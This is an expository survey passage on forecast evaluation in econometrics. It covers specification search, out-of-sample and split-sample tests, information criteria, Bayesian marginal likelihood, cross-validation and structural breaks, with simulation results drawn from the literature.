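Hansen and Timmermann's simulated researcher looks at every model's out-of-sample score and reports the best. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee had recommended a stricter procedure, searching only in the early data and using the later data once. Clark tested that procedure in a working paper that the *Journal of Forecasting* published in 2004.

The simulated outcome depends only on its own previous value. The simulated researcher starts with a regression on up to 20 irrelevant predictors, drops the least significant one, re-estimates, and repeats until every remaining predictor is significant. At a 10% significance level, this procedure leaves at least one irrelevant predictor in the model nearly 70% of the time with 10 candidates and about 90% of the time with 20.

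If any predictors survive, the researcher then compares the model's forecasts with those of a model that has none of them. Clark used two tests of equal accuracy and two encompassing tests. The results below are for 10 candidates, with 100 observations for estimation and 20 for forecasting. They show how often each test wrongly endorsed a model that the search had produced:

| Test | Search used only the first 100 observations | Search used all 120 observations |
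|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, regression-based | 4.6% | 22.4% |
| Encompassing, regression-based | 8.1% | 30.3% |
| Equal accuracy, F-type | 11.9% | 40.6% |
| Encompassing, the version by Clark and McCracken | 20.2% | 50.6% |

The rates in the first column are low because the search had no access to the last 20 observations. A stricter threshold can't explain them, because these tests, unlike the comparison in Hansen and Timmermann's simulations, use critical values that allow for estimation error. The rates stayed about the same as the number of candidates rose from 3 to 20, so more searching in the first 100 observations didn't make the later test less reliable.

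The second column describes what Clark says many researchers do. They choose the model using all the data, re-estimate it on the early part, and then "forecast" the later part. The later data aren't used to estimate the coefficients, but they do influence the choice of predictors, so the forecasts give little protection against overfitting from the model search.

Clark also ran an ordinary F-test of the selected predictors on the reserved observations alone, and its false-alarm rate was about right too, so reserving data controls false alarms even without forecasting. Forecasting adds power because it uses coefficients estimated on the longer early sample. In one experiment with a real predictor and 20 reserved observations, the F-test detected the predictor 16.5% of the time, while three of the forecast-based tests detected it between 35% and 64% of the time. The test with the highest power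 also had the highest false-alarm rate, which explains part of its lead.

The tests had less power with realistic data. Clark used 19 actual US macroeconomic series as candidate predictors and reserved 27 quarters for testing. The search at the 10% level chose worthless predictors 87% of the time, but only 4% and 6% of the resulting models passed the two regression-based tests. In a version where past consumer spending did help to predict the outcome, and the search found exactly the right model, that model passed the four forecast tests only 18% to 29% of the time.

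The protection also depends on the researcher using the reserved data only once. A reader can rarely check this, and a researcher who has seen a poor score has a reason to try again. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2011), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, treat this as a problem of incentives. From a Bayesian point of view, holding back data is wasteful because all of it should be used to judge the models. But if modellers search and then misrepresent how well their models fit, a policy-maker can discourage this by withholding some of the data from them.

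An out-of-sample test can still be corrected after several models have competed on the same reserved data. Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, scores every model out of sample against a benchmark. It then uses a bootstrap to estimate how good the best score would probably be if no model were really better than the benchmark, and compares the actual best score with that estimate. Clark and McCracken later developed a similar procedure for nested models. Like Inoue and Kilian's in-sample correction, a reality check requires the full list of models tried.

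### Searching over the split

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often a researcher would get a false positive by keeping the model fixed but trying every starting date for the evaluation between 10% and 90% of the way through the data. With one worthless extra predictor, a nominal 5% test gives a significant result for at least one starting date 15% of the time. With five, the rate is nearly 22%, and for a nominal 10% test it is 38%.

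Late splits are the most likely to mislead, because when the predictor is worthless, the most favourable split tends to fall near the end of the record, where only a few forecasts remain to be scored. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the way through the record is enough to double the 5% false-positive rate. A real effect usually gives its strongest result with an early split, so there is some reason to doubt a predictor that succeeds only in a short final stretch.

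The choice of starting date can greatly change out-of-sample results in real data. In a study of monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010, the out-of-sample statistic for one model ranged from -6.77 to 2.01 depending on the starting date. As with the choice of predictors, this can mislead even if no individual researcher searched over dates, because later studies may adopt the dates that gave favourable results in earlier ones.

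Hansen and Timmermann suggest computing a p-value for every admissible date and applying a stricter standard to the smallest. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address the related choice of how much data to use for estimation. They compute the test over a wide range of window sizes, take either the largest or the average statistic, and use critical values that account for trying all the sizes.

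Both methods set a stricter standard than necessary for a researcher who fixed one split in advance and never looked at another. A p-value of 3% would have been significant for her without a correction, but it is far from significant under the first method. Rossi and Inoue point out that testing across window sizes also has a benefit, since a test at a single size may miss predictive ability that would show up at another. Correcting for the split doesn't correct for a search over predictors, so a study that tried 20 predictors and ten starting dates has to account for both.

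### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have argued about a more general version of this question since the nineteenth century: whether a fact supports a theory more when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it (accommodation). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) separates two ways of answering yes. On the strong view, prediction is better in itself. On the weak view, a successful prediction matters only as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method.

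In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, prediction looks clearly better than fitting known results. One person watches 99 coin tosses that follow no apparent pattern, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. Marc Lange changed one detail: the 99 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Now both people predict tails for the last toss, and there is little reason to trust one more than the other. The order of events is the same in both versions, so it can't be what made the second person more trustworthy in the first.

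Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that the difference in evidential value between prediction and accommodation is often due to overfitting. In their view, accommodation is a defective method only when the scientist's way of fitting the data doesn't guard against overfitting. If we know that a theorist balanced fit against simplicity, we have little reason to discount the fit. A successful prediction can be indirect evidence that the theory was not overfitted when we can't see how the theorist worked.

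This weak view matches the statistical results fairly closely. A model's success on data not used in the search is most informative to a reader who doesn't know which models the researcher tried and so can't correct for the search.

Deborah Mayo draws a similar distinction by asking how likely a hypothesis was to pass a test if it were false. A class's average test score is calculated entirely from the data, yet the data support it as well as they could support anything, because a wrong average wouldn't have fitted. She contrasts this with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits. Its hypothesis also came from the data, but the study was likely to find some strong correlations even if none were real.

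Philosophers also disagree about what makes something a prediction. Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that the early literature commonly used timing as the criterion. Many later writers ask instead whether the theorist used the fact in building the theory. A pseudo-out-of-sample forecast can count as a prediction only in the second sense, since the later data already exist. Even then, a theorist who already knows a result may unknowingly shape the theory to fit it, a difficulty the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Michael Gardner. An economist who lived through the 1990s and reserves that decade for testing still knows which variables turned out to matter, even if she keeps its data out of the regressions.

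## Choosing the model that will forecast best from limited data

A model can describe a process correctly and still forecast it worse than a simpler model that is wrong. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated this with two standard models of a single series. In an AR(1) model, each value is a fraction of the previous value plus a random shock. An ARMA(1,1) model also includes the previous shock, which requires one more coefficient. Costantini and Kunst generated series of 50 and 100 observations from ARMA(1,1) processes with many different coefficients, fitted both models to each series and forecast the next value. The AR(1) model, though wrong, had the lower mean squared error over a sizeable part of the range of coefficients. It did better over a smaller part of the range with 100 observations than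 with 50.

Whether to use a real predictor in a forecast therefore depends on how large its coefficient is and how precisely the available data can estimate it.

### When an extra term improves the forecast

Suppose the outcome is $y=\beta x+u$, where $x$ has mean zero and variance $s^2$ and the noise $u$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The smaller model leaves out $x$ and always forecasts zero. The larger model forecasts $\hat\beta x$, where $\hat\beta$ is an unbiased estimate from earlier data. The expected squared errors are

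$$\text{without } x:\ \sigma^2+\beta^2s^2\qquad\qquad \text{with } x:\ \sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)\,s^2$$

Leaving out the term costs its squared effect, and including it costs the variance of its estimate. Including it therefore lowers the expected error only if

$$\beta^2>\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{|\beta|}{se(\hat\beta)}>1$$

The ratio on the right, the noncentral t-value, is the true coefficient divided by its standard error in the estimation sample. If both models contain other predictors, the same rule applies to the part of $x$ that those predictors don't explain.

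In the earlier example of the line and the curve, the noncentral t-value of a bend of 0.2 rises from 0.50 in year five to 1.73 in year eight, which is why the curve comes to forecast better than the line.

Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, simulated data based on the relationship between US core inflation and an index of business activity. With the variances they chose, the index improves inflation forecasts only if its coefficient is above about 0.17 with an estimation window of 50 observations, or about 0.08 with a window of 200. Under a rolling window, their condition for equal accuracy is the rule above. Under an expanding window, the threshold is lower because the estimates improve as the window grows. For example, when the number of forecasts equals the number of observations in the first estimation sample, the two models are equally accurate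 on average if the noncentral t-value in that sample is 0.83.

Researchers can't observe the noncentral t-value. They can observe only the ordinary t-statistic, whose square is on average one higher than the square of the noncentral value. A significance test at the 5% level is a poor substitute for the rule. A predictor with a noncentral t-value of 2 would improve the forecasts, but the test misses it nearly half the time.

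### Equal accuracy in the population and in practice

Kenneth West's 1996 theory of out-of-sample tests, which Clark and McCracken extended to nested models, is about how accurate forecasts would be if the researcher knew the population coefficients. By that standard, two nested models are equally accurate only if the larger model's extra coefficients are exactly zero.

*Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (Giacomini and White, 2006) instead compares forecasts made with estimated coefficients. Two nested models are then equally accurate on average when the squared effect of the extra term equals the variance added by estimating it. A test of equal accuracy can therefore favour the smaller model even when the larger one is true.

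Standard large-sample theory doesn't work for this hypothesis, because estimation error disappears as the estimation sample grows and the larger model then always forecasts better. Giacomini and White therefore keep the estimation window at a fixed length while the number of forecasts grows, which rules out an expanding window. Clark and McCracken later accommodated the expanding window by letting the extra coefficient shrink as the sample grows, much as Inoue and Kilian did in their power study. Clark and McCracken's bootstrap critical values are valid in large samples for one extra predictor, and for several if the forecasts are one step ahead and the error variance is constant.

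Giacomini and White also proposed a more ambitious test of whether current information can predict which forecast will be more accurate at a particular future date. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have the same expected accuracy at every date, given what the forecaster knows then. The one-term example shows why this hypothesis is hard to satisfy. Once the researcher has computed $\hat\beta$, the expected gain from using the predictor is

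$$x^2\left[\beta^2-(\hat\beta-\beta)^2\right]$$

Unless $x$ is zero, the gain is zero only if the estimate is exactly zero or twice the true coefficient. A rolling window gives a new estimate at each date, so this won't keep happening. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that the hypothesis cannot be valid under a rolling window. McCracken (2020) set out to show that the hypothesis can hold but is unlikely to. The objection in the one-term case doesn't apply to equal accuracy on average, which requires only that gains at some dates offset losses at others.

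Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose a popular adjustment that is easy to mistake for an answer to the forecaster's question. To correct for the noise that a larger model adds by estimating worthless coefficients, they add back the squared difference between the two forecasts:

$$f_t=e_{small,t}^2-\left[e_{large,t}^2-(\hat y_{small,t}-\hat y_{large,t})^2\right]$$

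A researcher divides the average of $f_t$ by its standard error and rejects the smaller model at about the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645. In 48 sets of simulations with a nominal 10% level, the adjusted test rejected a true null between 5% and 10% of the time. Without the adjustment, the median rejection rate was below 1%.

In the one-term example, the expected difference in squared errors is $s^2[\beta^2-\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)]$. The adjustment adds $s^2[\beta^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)]$ on average, so the total is $2s^2\beta^2$. This is positive whenever the true coefficient isn't zero, including when the larger model forecasts worse. The adjusted test is therefore another test of whether the true coefficient is zero, and even when it rejects zero, a forecaster may do better without the predictor.

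### Diebold's case for using all the data

Diebold argues that researchers choosing between models should almost always use a criterion computed on the full sample. He starts with the F-test for two nested linear models with normal errors, which he calls uniformly most powerful. A one-sided t-test can have more power, but it also uses the full sample. For nonlinear models or other error distributions, he cites the long-established result that three full-sample tests, the likelihood-ratio, Lagrange multiplier and Wald tests, have the highest power against small effects in large samples.

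His second argument is Bayesian. A Bayesian compares models by their posterior odds, which depend on the data $y$ only through the Bayes factor, the first ratio on the right:

$$\frac{p(M_1|y)}{p(M_2|y)}=\frac{p(y|M_1)}{p(y|M_2)}\times\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)},\qquad p(y|M)=\int p(y|\theta,M)\,p(\theta|M)\,d\theta$$

The marginal likelihood $p(y|M)$ is the probability of the data under model $M$, averaged over the prior for the coefficients $\theta$. Comparing models by marginal likelihood works whether or not they are nested, and Diebold emphasizes that the comparison conditions on all the observed data.

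When there are many candidate models, he recommends the two best-known information criteria, Akaike's (AIC) and Schwarz's (SIC, also called BIC):

$$AIC=2k-2\ln L,\qquad SIC=k\ln T-2\ln L$$

Here $L$ is the maximized likelihood, $k$ the number of coefficients and $T$ the number of observations, and the researcher picks the model with the lowest value. For linear regressions with normal errors, the same rankings come from multiplying the in-sample mean squared error by a penalty:

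$$AIC:\ e^{2k/T}\times MSE,\qquad SIC:\ T^{k/T}\times MSE$$

Diebold argues that good estimates of out-of-sample error usually come from measuring a model's error on all the data, then adjusting it upward because the model was fitted to the same data. With five coefficients and 50 observations, AIC raises the in-sample error by 22% and SIC by 48%.

Each penalty also implies a significance level. Adding one worthless coefficient lowers $-2\ln L$ by roughly its squared t-statistic, so a researcher using AIC keeps a predictor if its squared t-statistic exceeds 2. Costantini and Kunst note that this corresponds to a test at almost the 16% level. The squared t-statistic averages 2 when the noncentral t-value is 1, so AIC is a natural estimate of the rule for one extra term. Under SIC, the squared t-statistic must exceed $\ln T$, which corresponds to a level of 4.8% with 50 observations and 0.9%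 with 1,000.

SIC is consistent and AIC is efficient, and it appears that no method of model selection can be both. A method is consistent if, when the true model is one of a fixed set of candidates, the probability of choosing it approaches one as the sample grows. It is efficient if, when the true model is not among the candidates and the set of candidates keeps growing, it chooses the best available approximations as the sample grows. Diebold finds efficiency more compelling because the true process is never among the models an economist considers.

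He then asks whether any out-of-sample method can compete. His main candidate is predictive least squares, which chooses the model with the lowest mean squared forecast error over an expanding window:

$$PLS=\frac{1}{T-t^*}\sum_{t=t^*+1}^{T}e_{t|t-1}^2$$

Here $t^*$ is the last observation before the forecasts start and $e_{t|t-1}$ is the one-period-ahead forecast error. C. Z. Wei proved in 1992 that this method is consistent, but Diebold notes that nobody had shown it to be efficient. SIC is also consistent, easier to compute and based on all the data, so Diebold expects it to do better in finite samples.

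### What the split does to predictive least squares

Wei's result assumes that the forecasts start almost at the beginning of the record. Applied researchers more often reserve a fixed share of the data for the first estimation. As Costantini and Kunst describe the theory, predictive least squares then behaves like AIC and keeps choosing too large a model in some fraction of cases.

The size of that fraction follows from Hansen and Timmermann's large-sample distribution for the out-of-sample statistic. For two worthless extra predictors and an expanding window, the probability that the larger model has the lower forecast error is

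$$\tfrac12\,\rho^{\,1/\sqrt{1-\rho}}$$

The probability that an out-of-sample comparison selects a worthless pair of predictors is 28% if the first estimation uses three quarters of the data ($\rho=0.75$), 19% for $\rho=0.5$, 10% for $\rho=0.25$ and 0.5% for $\rho=0.01$. More data doesn't reduce this probability unless $\rho$ gets smaller too. For AIC it is 13.5%, and for SIC it is $1/T$. A midpoint split therefore selects worthless pairs more often than AIC does, even though many researchers use such a split to protect against overfitting.

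Inoue and Kilian, in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (2006), compared the two approaches by how well they minimize the true out-of-sample error, allowing for all the candidate models to be wrong. They show that if the process is stationary and other suitable conditions hold, information criteria will select the best approximation among the candidates as the sample grows. This extends their earlier argument from testing whether a predictor is real to choosing a model for forecasting, but it is still a large-sample result.

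Some researchers switch to the more complex model only if its out-of-sample advantage is statistically significant. In *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test* (2011), Costantini and Kunst tested whether this improves the next forecast. When they generated 100 observations from an ARMA(1,1) process, requiring significance made the forecasts worse for almost all coefficient values. The exceptions were some values for which the simpler AR(1) model was correct. In a second experiment, the true process was more complicated than either candidate. Requiring significance improved the forecasts in 34 of 48 designs with 100 observations and in 25 of 48 with 200, largely because the default model, an autoregression with two lags, usually forecast better anyway. The requirement favors whichever model is the default, so it helps only when that model is a good choice.

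### The marginal likelihood is also a record of forecasts

Diebold describes the marginal likelihood as "a full-sample construct, not a (pseudo-) out-of-sample predictive likelihood." The first half of this is right, but the contrast in the second half is not. By the ordinary rules of probability, the joint probability of the data is the probability of the first observation, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

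$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T|M)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\,|\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},M)$$

*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out that the marginal likelihood has a predictive interpretation, because each of its factors is the probability the model gave to an observation using only the observations before it. The log marginal likelihood is thus the total score from one-step-ahead forecasts over an expanding window. The statistician Philip Dawid called this way of judging models "prequential", short for predictive sequential.

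Because the identity is exact, the Bayes factor is both a full-sample comparison of models and a comparison of their sequential forecasts. Unlike predictive least squares, it scores the whole forecast distribution instead of only the squared error of a point forecast, and it starts with the first observation, which the model must forecast from the prior alone.

Those first forecasts can determine the result of the comparison. For example, 100 independent observations with a noise variance of one and an average of 0.25 give a t-statistic of 2.5. The smaller model sets the mean to zero, and the larger one gives the mean a normal prior centred on zero. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the larger model for three priors. The last column leaves out the scores for the first ten observations, which are used only for training and are also assumed to average 0.25.

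| Standard deviation of the prior | All 100 forecasts scored | First 10 used for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 5.3 |

With the narrowest prior, the data mildly favour the larger model, and with the widest they favour the smaller one by 44 to 1. A researcher might choose a wide prior to be neutral about the mean, but under that prior the first observation could easily be 50 or -80. When the observation is near zero, the larger model gets a very poor score. If the first observation is 0.25, that one forecast accounts for about 93% of the change in the log Bayes factor between the narrowest and widest priors.

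In leave-p-out cross-validation, a researcher withholds $p$ observations, estimates the model on the rest, and scores its predictions for the withheld ones. In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, Fong and Holmes (2019) prove that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to doing this for every value of $p$ and every possible set of withheld observations, scored by the logarithm of the predictive probability. Some of those sets leave almost no data for estimation, so the prior has a large influence. They suggest scoring only after a training phase.

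The last column shows that this nearly removes the effect of the prior, but the length of the training phase now matters. With the first 50 observations used for training, and an average of 0.25 in both halves, the Bayes factor for a wide prior drops from 5.3 to 3.4. For a very wide prior, it satisfies

$$2\log(\text{Bayes factor})=W_n-W_{n_\rho}+\log\rho$$

This is Hansen and Timmermann's expression for the out-of-sample statistic when the larger model has one extra coefficient. So a Bayesian who trains on the first part of the data makes essentially the same comparison as an econometrician who uses an expanding window, and both subtract the early evidence. If the prior instead contains about as much information as one observation, twice the log Bayes factor is roughly $W_n-\log n$, which is the SIC rule. The full-sample and sequential methods therefore differ mainly in when scoring starts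 and where the first forecasts come from. Diebold's warning about discarded data applies to sequential forecasting only when scoring starts late.

### How averaging repairs a split

Hirano and Wright (2017), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, compared the accuracy of forecasts made after choosing predictors in several ways. They studied weak predictors, whose effects are about as large as the error in estimating them. The methods included AIC, out-of-sample selection, and splitting the data to choose the model on one part and estimate its coefficients on the other. The out-of-sample and split-sample methods, in their usual form, did poorly for many effect sizes.

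They isolated the source of the inefficiency mathematically, and a simple case shows how a split can cause it. Estimate the coefficient of one predictor on the first half of the data, keep the predictor if it lowers the squared error on the second half, and then re-estimate the coefficient on all the data. Let $X$ be the full-sample t-statistic and $W$ the difference between the estimates from the two halves, scaled to have a variance of one. For positive $X$, the researcher keeps the predictor when

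$$-X<W<\frac{X}{3}$$

If the true coefficient is constant and the observations are independent, $W$ contains no information about the coefficient. A predictor with a full-sample t-statistic of 2 then passes 72% of the time, and whether it passes depends only on which observations happened to come first.

A researcher can remove this noise by reordering the data many times, repeating the selection, and averaging the resulting forecasts. By the Rao-Blackwell theorem, this can't increase the expected squared error. The table gives the expected error that each method adds to the unavoidable noise in large samples, in units of the error from estimating the coefficient.

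| Method | Noncentral t = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the predictor | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Always use it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose by AIC | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.64 | 1.27 |
| Choose by one midpoint split | 0.61 | 1.09 | 1.93 | 2.44 |
| Average the split over reorderings | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.18 | 1.36 |

The single split does much worse than AIC for the stronger predictors because it often drops them by chance. Averaging improves it at every effect size, and it then beats AIC in three of the four columns. The gain comes partly from avoiding an all-or-nothing choice, since at a t-statistic of 2 the averaged forecast uses 72% of the estimated coefficient. No method is best at every effect size. When the noncentral t-value is 2 or 3, always using the predictor beats every method of deciding whether to use it.

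Hirano and Wright developed a simulation procedure that improves the out-of-sample and split-sample methods for every effect size in their framework. They also studied bagging (bootstrap aggregation), in which the researcher draws many artificial samples from the data, repeats the whole selection on each one and averages the forecasts. In a 2014 presentation of the work, they ranked the methods without bagging roughly as AIC first, out-of-sample selection second and the split sample last. Bagging generally reversed this order.

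These results support Diebold's claim that an ordinary split is inefficient, but they don't support choosing one model by AIC as the best alternative. In the simple case, averaging over all the orderings also makes the forecast depend only on the full-sample estimate, which removes any information about whether the predictor worked better early or late.

### Cross-validation and in-sample error

Cross-validation is the usual choice in machine learning. In the K-fold version, the researcher divides the data into $K$ groups, estimates the model on all but one, scores it on the group left out, and repeats until each group has been left out once. Every observation contributes to both estimation and scoring, although in a time series this means using later data to predict earlier data.

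Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, compare cross-validation with reporting the model's error on its own training data. They prove that, for a wide range of models, K-fold cross-validation is no better in large samples, either in its bias or in the accuracy of its confidence intervals. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which holds out one observation at a time, can have less bias, but the improvement is negligible compared with the random variation in the estimate.

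This is compatible with the earlier finding that fitting $k$ coefficients opens a gap of $2k$ times the noise variance between the sums of squared errors on old and new data. As the sample grows, the gap per observation shrinks faster than the sampling variation. For a regression with five coefficients, 1,000 observations and normal errors, training error is too low by about 1% of the noise variance, while its standard deviation is about 4.5%. With ten coefficients and 50 observations, it is too low by 40% and the standard deviation is only 20%, so a large-sample theorem is of little use.

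Estimating one model's error is also easier than choosing between two models. When a researcher scores nested models on the same data, much of the random variation is common to both and cancels. The bias in raw fit doesn't cancel, because it is greater for the larger model. Iyengar and colleagues' result is therefore a reason not to assume that cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy better than raw fit does, but it doesn't justify choosing models by raw fit.

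Even a proper holdout can mislead when a method has very many coefficients. In *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, Escanciano and Parra (2024) studied methods such as the lasso, a regression that shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero. They asked when the usual interval, the out-of-sample error plus or minus two standard errors, is valid for the error the method would have with its population coefficients. The two key conditions they found are that the loss function used for scoring should match the one used for estimation, and that the estimates must converge quickly enough. If convergence is slow, scoring more forecasts narrows the interval without removing the estimation error, so the interval can be narrow and still miss the error it is meant to cover.

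They recommend an evaluation sample that is small relative to the estimation sample, rather than the common equal split. Hansen and Timmermann's theory favours a larger evaluation sample for testing a few extra coefficients in a linear regression. In that setting even the first estimates are good, and a late split loses power because it leaves few forecasts to score. With thousands of coefficients, estimation is the harder problem. Forecasters who only want to know how the model performs as trained have less reason to worry about estimation error, because it is part of that performance.

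Diebold sees pseudo-out-of-sample comparisons as useful after a full-sample criterion has picked a model, because they can help a researcher learn when and why that model predicted better, for instance in recessions but not expansions. He adds that a realistic comparison needs the data as first published, because forecasters at the time did not have the revisions that agencies later make to most macroeconomic series. Clark and McCracken go further and consider changes in predictive ability the strongest argument for out-of-sample methods.

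## When the relationship changes over time

A full-sample test averages over the whole record, so it can support a relationship that no longer holds. This can mislead even a researcher who has plenty of data and tried only one model, which makes it a reason to use out-of-sample tests even when overfitting and specification search are not concerns.

### Whether a break can cause a false positive

Inoue and Kilian argue that structural change doesn't make in-sample tests unreliable. Under their null hypothesis, the predictor's coefficient is zero throughout the sample, so there is no relationship to break, and breaks can't cause false positives. Breaks can only affect power, and they think out-of-sample tests often lose more of it than in-sample tests do. If a predictor works for a fixed share of the sample and is useless for the rest, the in-sample F-test will detect it with near certainty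 in a long enough record. An out-of-sample test may miss it, depending on when the predictor worked and when the forecasts start.

This is correct for their null hypothesis, but the forecaster's null is that the predictor has no effect at the end of the record. If a predictor worked for thirty years and then stopped, a full-sample F-test may well reject, which is a false positive for the forecaster. The argument also covers only breaks in the coefficient under test. If the outcome's average level shifts, an unrelated predictor that drifts at the same time can look significant. Inoue and Kilian's assumptions exclude this case.

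They do give one counterexample to their claim about power. If the coefficient is $-c$ in the first half of the sample and $c$ in the second, the two effects cancel in the full-sample estimate. The F-test then has no power, while an out-of-sample test may have some. They call this a curiosity because the effect must change sign exactly halfway through the sample and keep exactly the same size. They write that even small deviations make the counterexample fail.

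That is true in a very long record but not in a typical one. Suppose an outcome has a mean of -0.5 for 90 observations and 0.5 for the next 110, with a noise variance of one. A full-sample test of whether the mean is zero will reject zero only about 10% of the time. Expanding-window forecasts don't solve the problem, because their estimates also mix the two periods. In the exact counterexample, a model that forecasts the average of all past observations does worse on average than one that always forecasts zero, wherever the evaluation starts. A rolling window can detect the effect once the window has dropped the first half of the data.

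Short episodes of predictability are a more common difficulty. Taylor (2019), in *Detecting Regimes of Predictability*, notes that standard full-sample tests have low power to detect them. Inoue and Kilian's near certainty of detection depends on the episode growing in proportion to the record. If a series has a mean of 0.5 for 50 observations and zero otherwise, a test on those 50 alone detects the nonzero mean about 94% of the time. A test on the whole record detects it about 41% of the time with 200 observations and 14% with 800.

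### Simulations with early and late breaks

In *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (2002), Clark and McCracken measured how the timing of a break affects each kind of test. They later published the work as *The power of tests of predictive ability in the presence of structural breaks* (2005). In the 2002 simulations, the outcome depends on its own previous value and, for part of the record, on the previous value of a predictor with a coefficient of 0.5. The smaller model leaves out the predictor.

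They generated 10,000 data sets of 200 observations for each design and ran every test at the 5% level. The forecasts used an expanding window and covered either the last 33 observations or the last 133. The table shows how often each test favoured the larger model.

| When the predictor worked | Full-sample F-test | Forecast accuracy, last 33 | Encompassing, last 33 | Forecast accuracy, last 133 |
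|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 observations | 48.0% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 2.4% |
| First 100 | 95.7% | 11.6% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| First 150 | 100% | 7.1% | 42.1% | 86.2% |
| Last 100 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Last 50 | 47.8% | 71.2% | 66.4% | 51.4% |
| Last 25 | 17.2% | 34.4% | 28.6% | 18.7% |

The F-test rejects about equally often whether the predictor worked only at the start or only at the end, because its rejection rate depends only on how long the predictor worked. The accuracy test on the last 33 observations separates the two cases well. It also has more power than the F-test when the predictor started working late, so Inoue and Kilian's power ranking can reverse when coefficients change.

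The choice of out-of-sample test matters too. When the predictor worked for the first 150 observations but was useless for the last 50, the encompassing test still favoured it 42% of the time. Clark and McCracken show in a simple case that this rate approaches one half in very long records if the effect ended before the forecasts began. The old data give the larger model a nonzero coefficient on the predictor, and whether its forecasts then appear to contain useful information depends on chance.

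A test by Chao, Corradi and Swanson avoids this by checking whether the smaller model's forecast errors are correlated with the predictor during the evaluation period. With 33 forecasts, it rejected the hypothesis of no correlation about 4% of the time when the predictor had stopped working by observation 150, and 82% to 85% of the time when the predictor had started working by then and continued to the end.

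Structural change is still not a sufficient reason to split the sample, because some full-sample tests are designed for it. Clark and McCracken included one by Barbara Rossi. Its null hypothesis is that the predictor has no effect and its coefficient is stable. The test rejected 89.0% of the time when the predictor worked for only the first 50 observations and 89.3% of the time when it worked for only the last 50, both far above the F-test's rates. But a rejection doesn't show whether the predictor started or stopped working, so the researcher still has to estimate when the relationship changed and in which direction.

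### An effect that ended and an effect that began

These differences can be calculated by hand in Clark and McCracken's simplest design, where the smaller model always forecasts zero and the larger one forecasts the average of all past observations. There are 200 observations with a noise variance of one, and the evaluation covers the last 33. After the first 100 observations, the true mean either falls from 0.5 to zero or rises from zero to 0.5. The rejection rates are from the simulations, and the other figures are averages from the formulas, leaving out small adjustments for noise in the test statistics.

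| | Effect ended halfway | Effect began halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample estimate of the mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wald statistic, all 200 observations | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Wald statistic, first 167 | 15.0 | 6.7 |
| Out-of-sample statistic | -2.5 | 5.8 |
| Full-sample F-test rejects | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Out-of-sample accuracy test rejects | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Error added to the next forecast by forecasting zero | 0 | 0.25 |
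| Error added by using the full-sample mean | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Error added by using the mean of the last 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The full-sample results are almost identical in the two cases, although the forecaster should use the smaller model in the first and the larger one in the second. Choosing by the out-of-sample test usually gives the right model. But in the second case, the larger model's next forecast is still only about half the true mean, because the model averages over the old data. The test compares only these two models, so it doesn't show that a shorter estimation window would do much better than either.

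The out-of-sample statistic in each column is the difference between the two Wald statistics above it. Hansen and Timmermann proved their version of this formula for constant coefficients, but the algebra for a simple mean also holds when there is a break. If the coefficient changes, subtracting the early evidence can help, because that evidence may no longer apply.

How much protection this gives depends on the split. Suppose the effect ends after a share $b$ of the record, and the forecasts start earlier, after a share $\rho$. In units of the squared effect times the number of observations, the larger model gains $b-\rho$ before the break and loses $b-b^2$ after it. The net gain is

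$$(b-\rho)-(b-b^2)=b^2-\rho$$

An out-of-sample score is an average, like in-sample fit, but over a shorter period. If forecasting starts a third of the way through the record, the larger model will still look better on average when the effect ended after about 58% of the record. This is why, 86% of the time, the accuracy test on 133 forecasts favoured a predictor that had been useless for the last 50 observations. An early split gives the test more power when the relationship is constant, but a late split is better at revealing that the relationship has ended.

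### Interest rates and GDP growth

Clark and McCracken also studied whether the spread between ten-year and one-year US interest rates predicts GDP growth. The full-sample test, which covers 1954–2000, strongly favours including the spread. Adding it to a simple model of GDP growth lowered the mean squared forecast error by 17% over 1971–85 but raised it by 61% over 1986–2000. They estimate that the coefficient on the spread dropped in 1984 from 2.04 to 0.35, which is not significantly different from zero.

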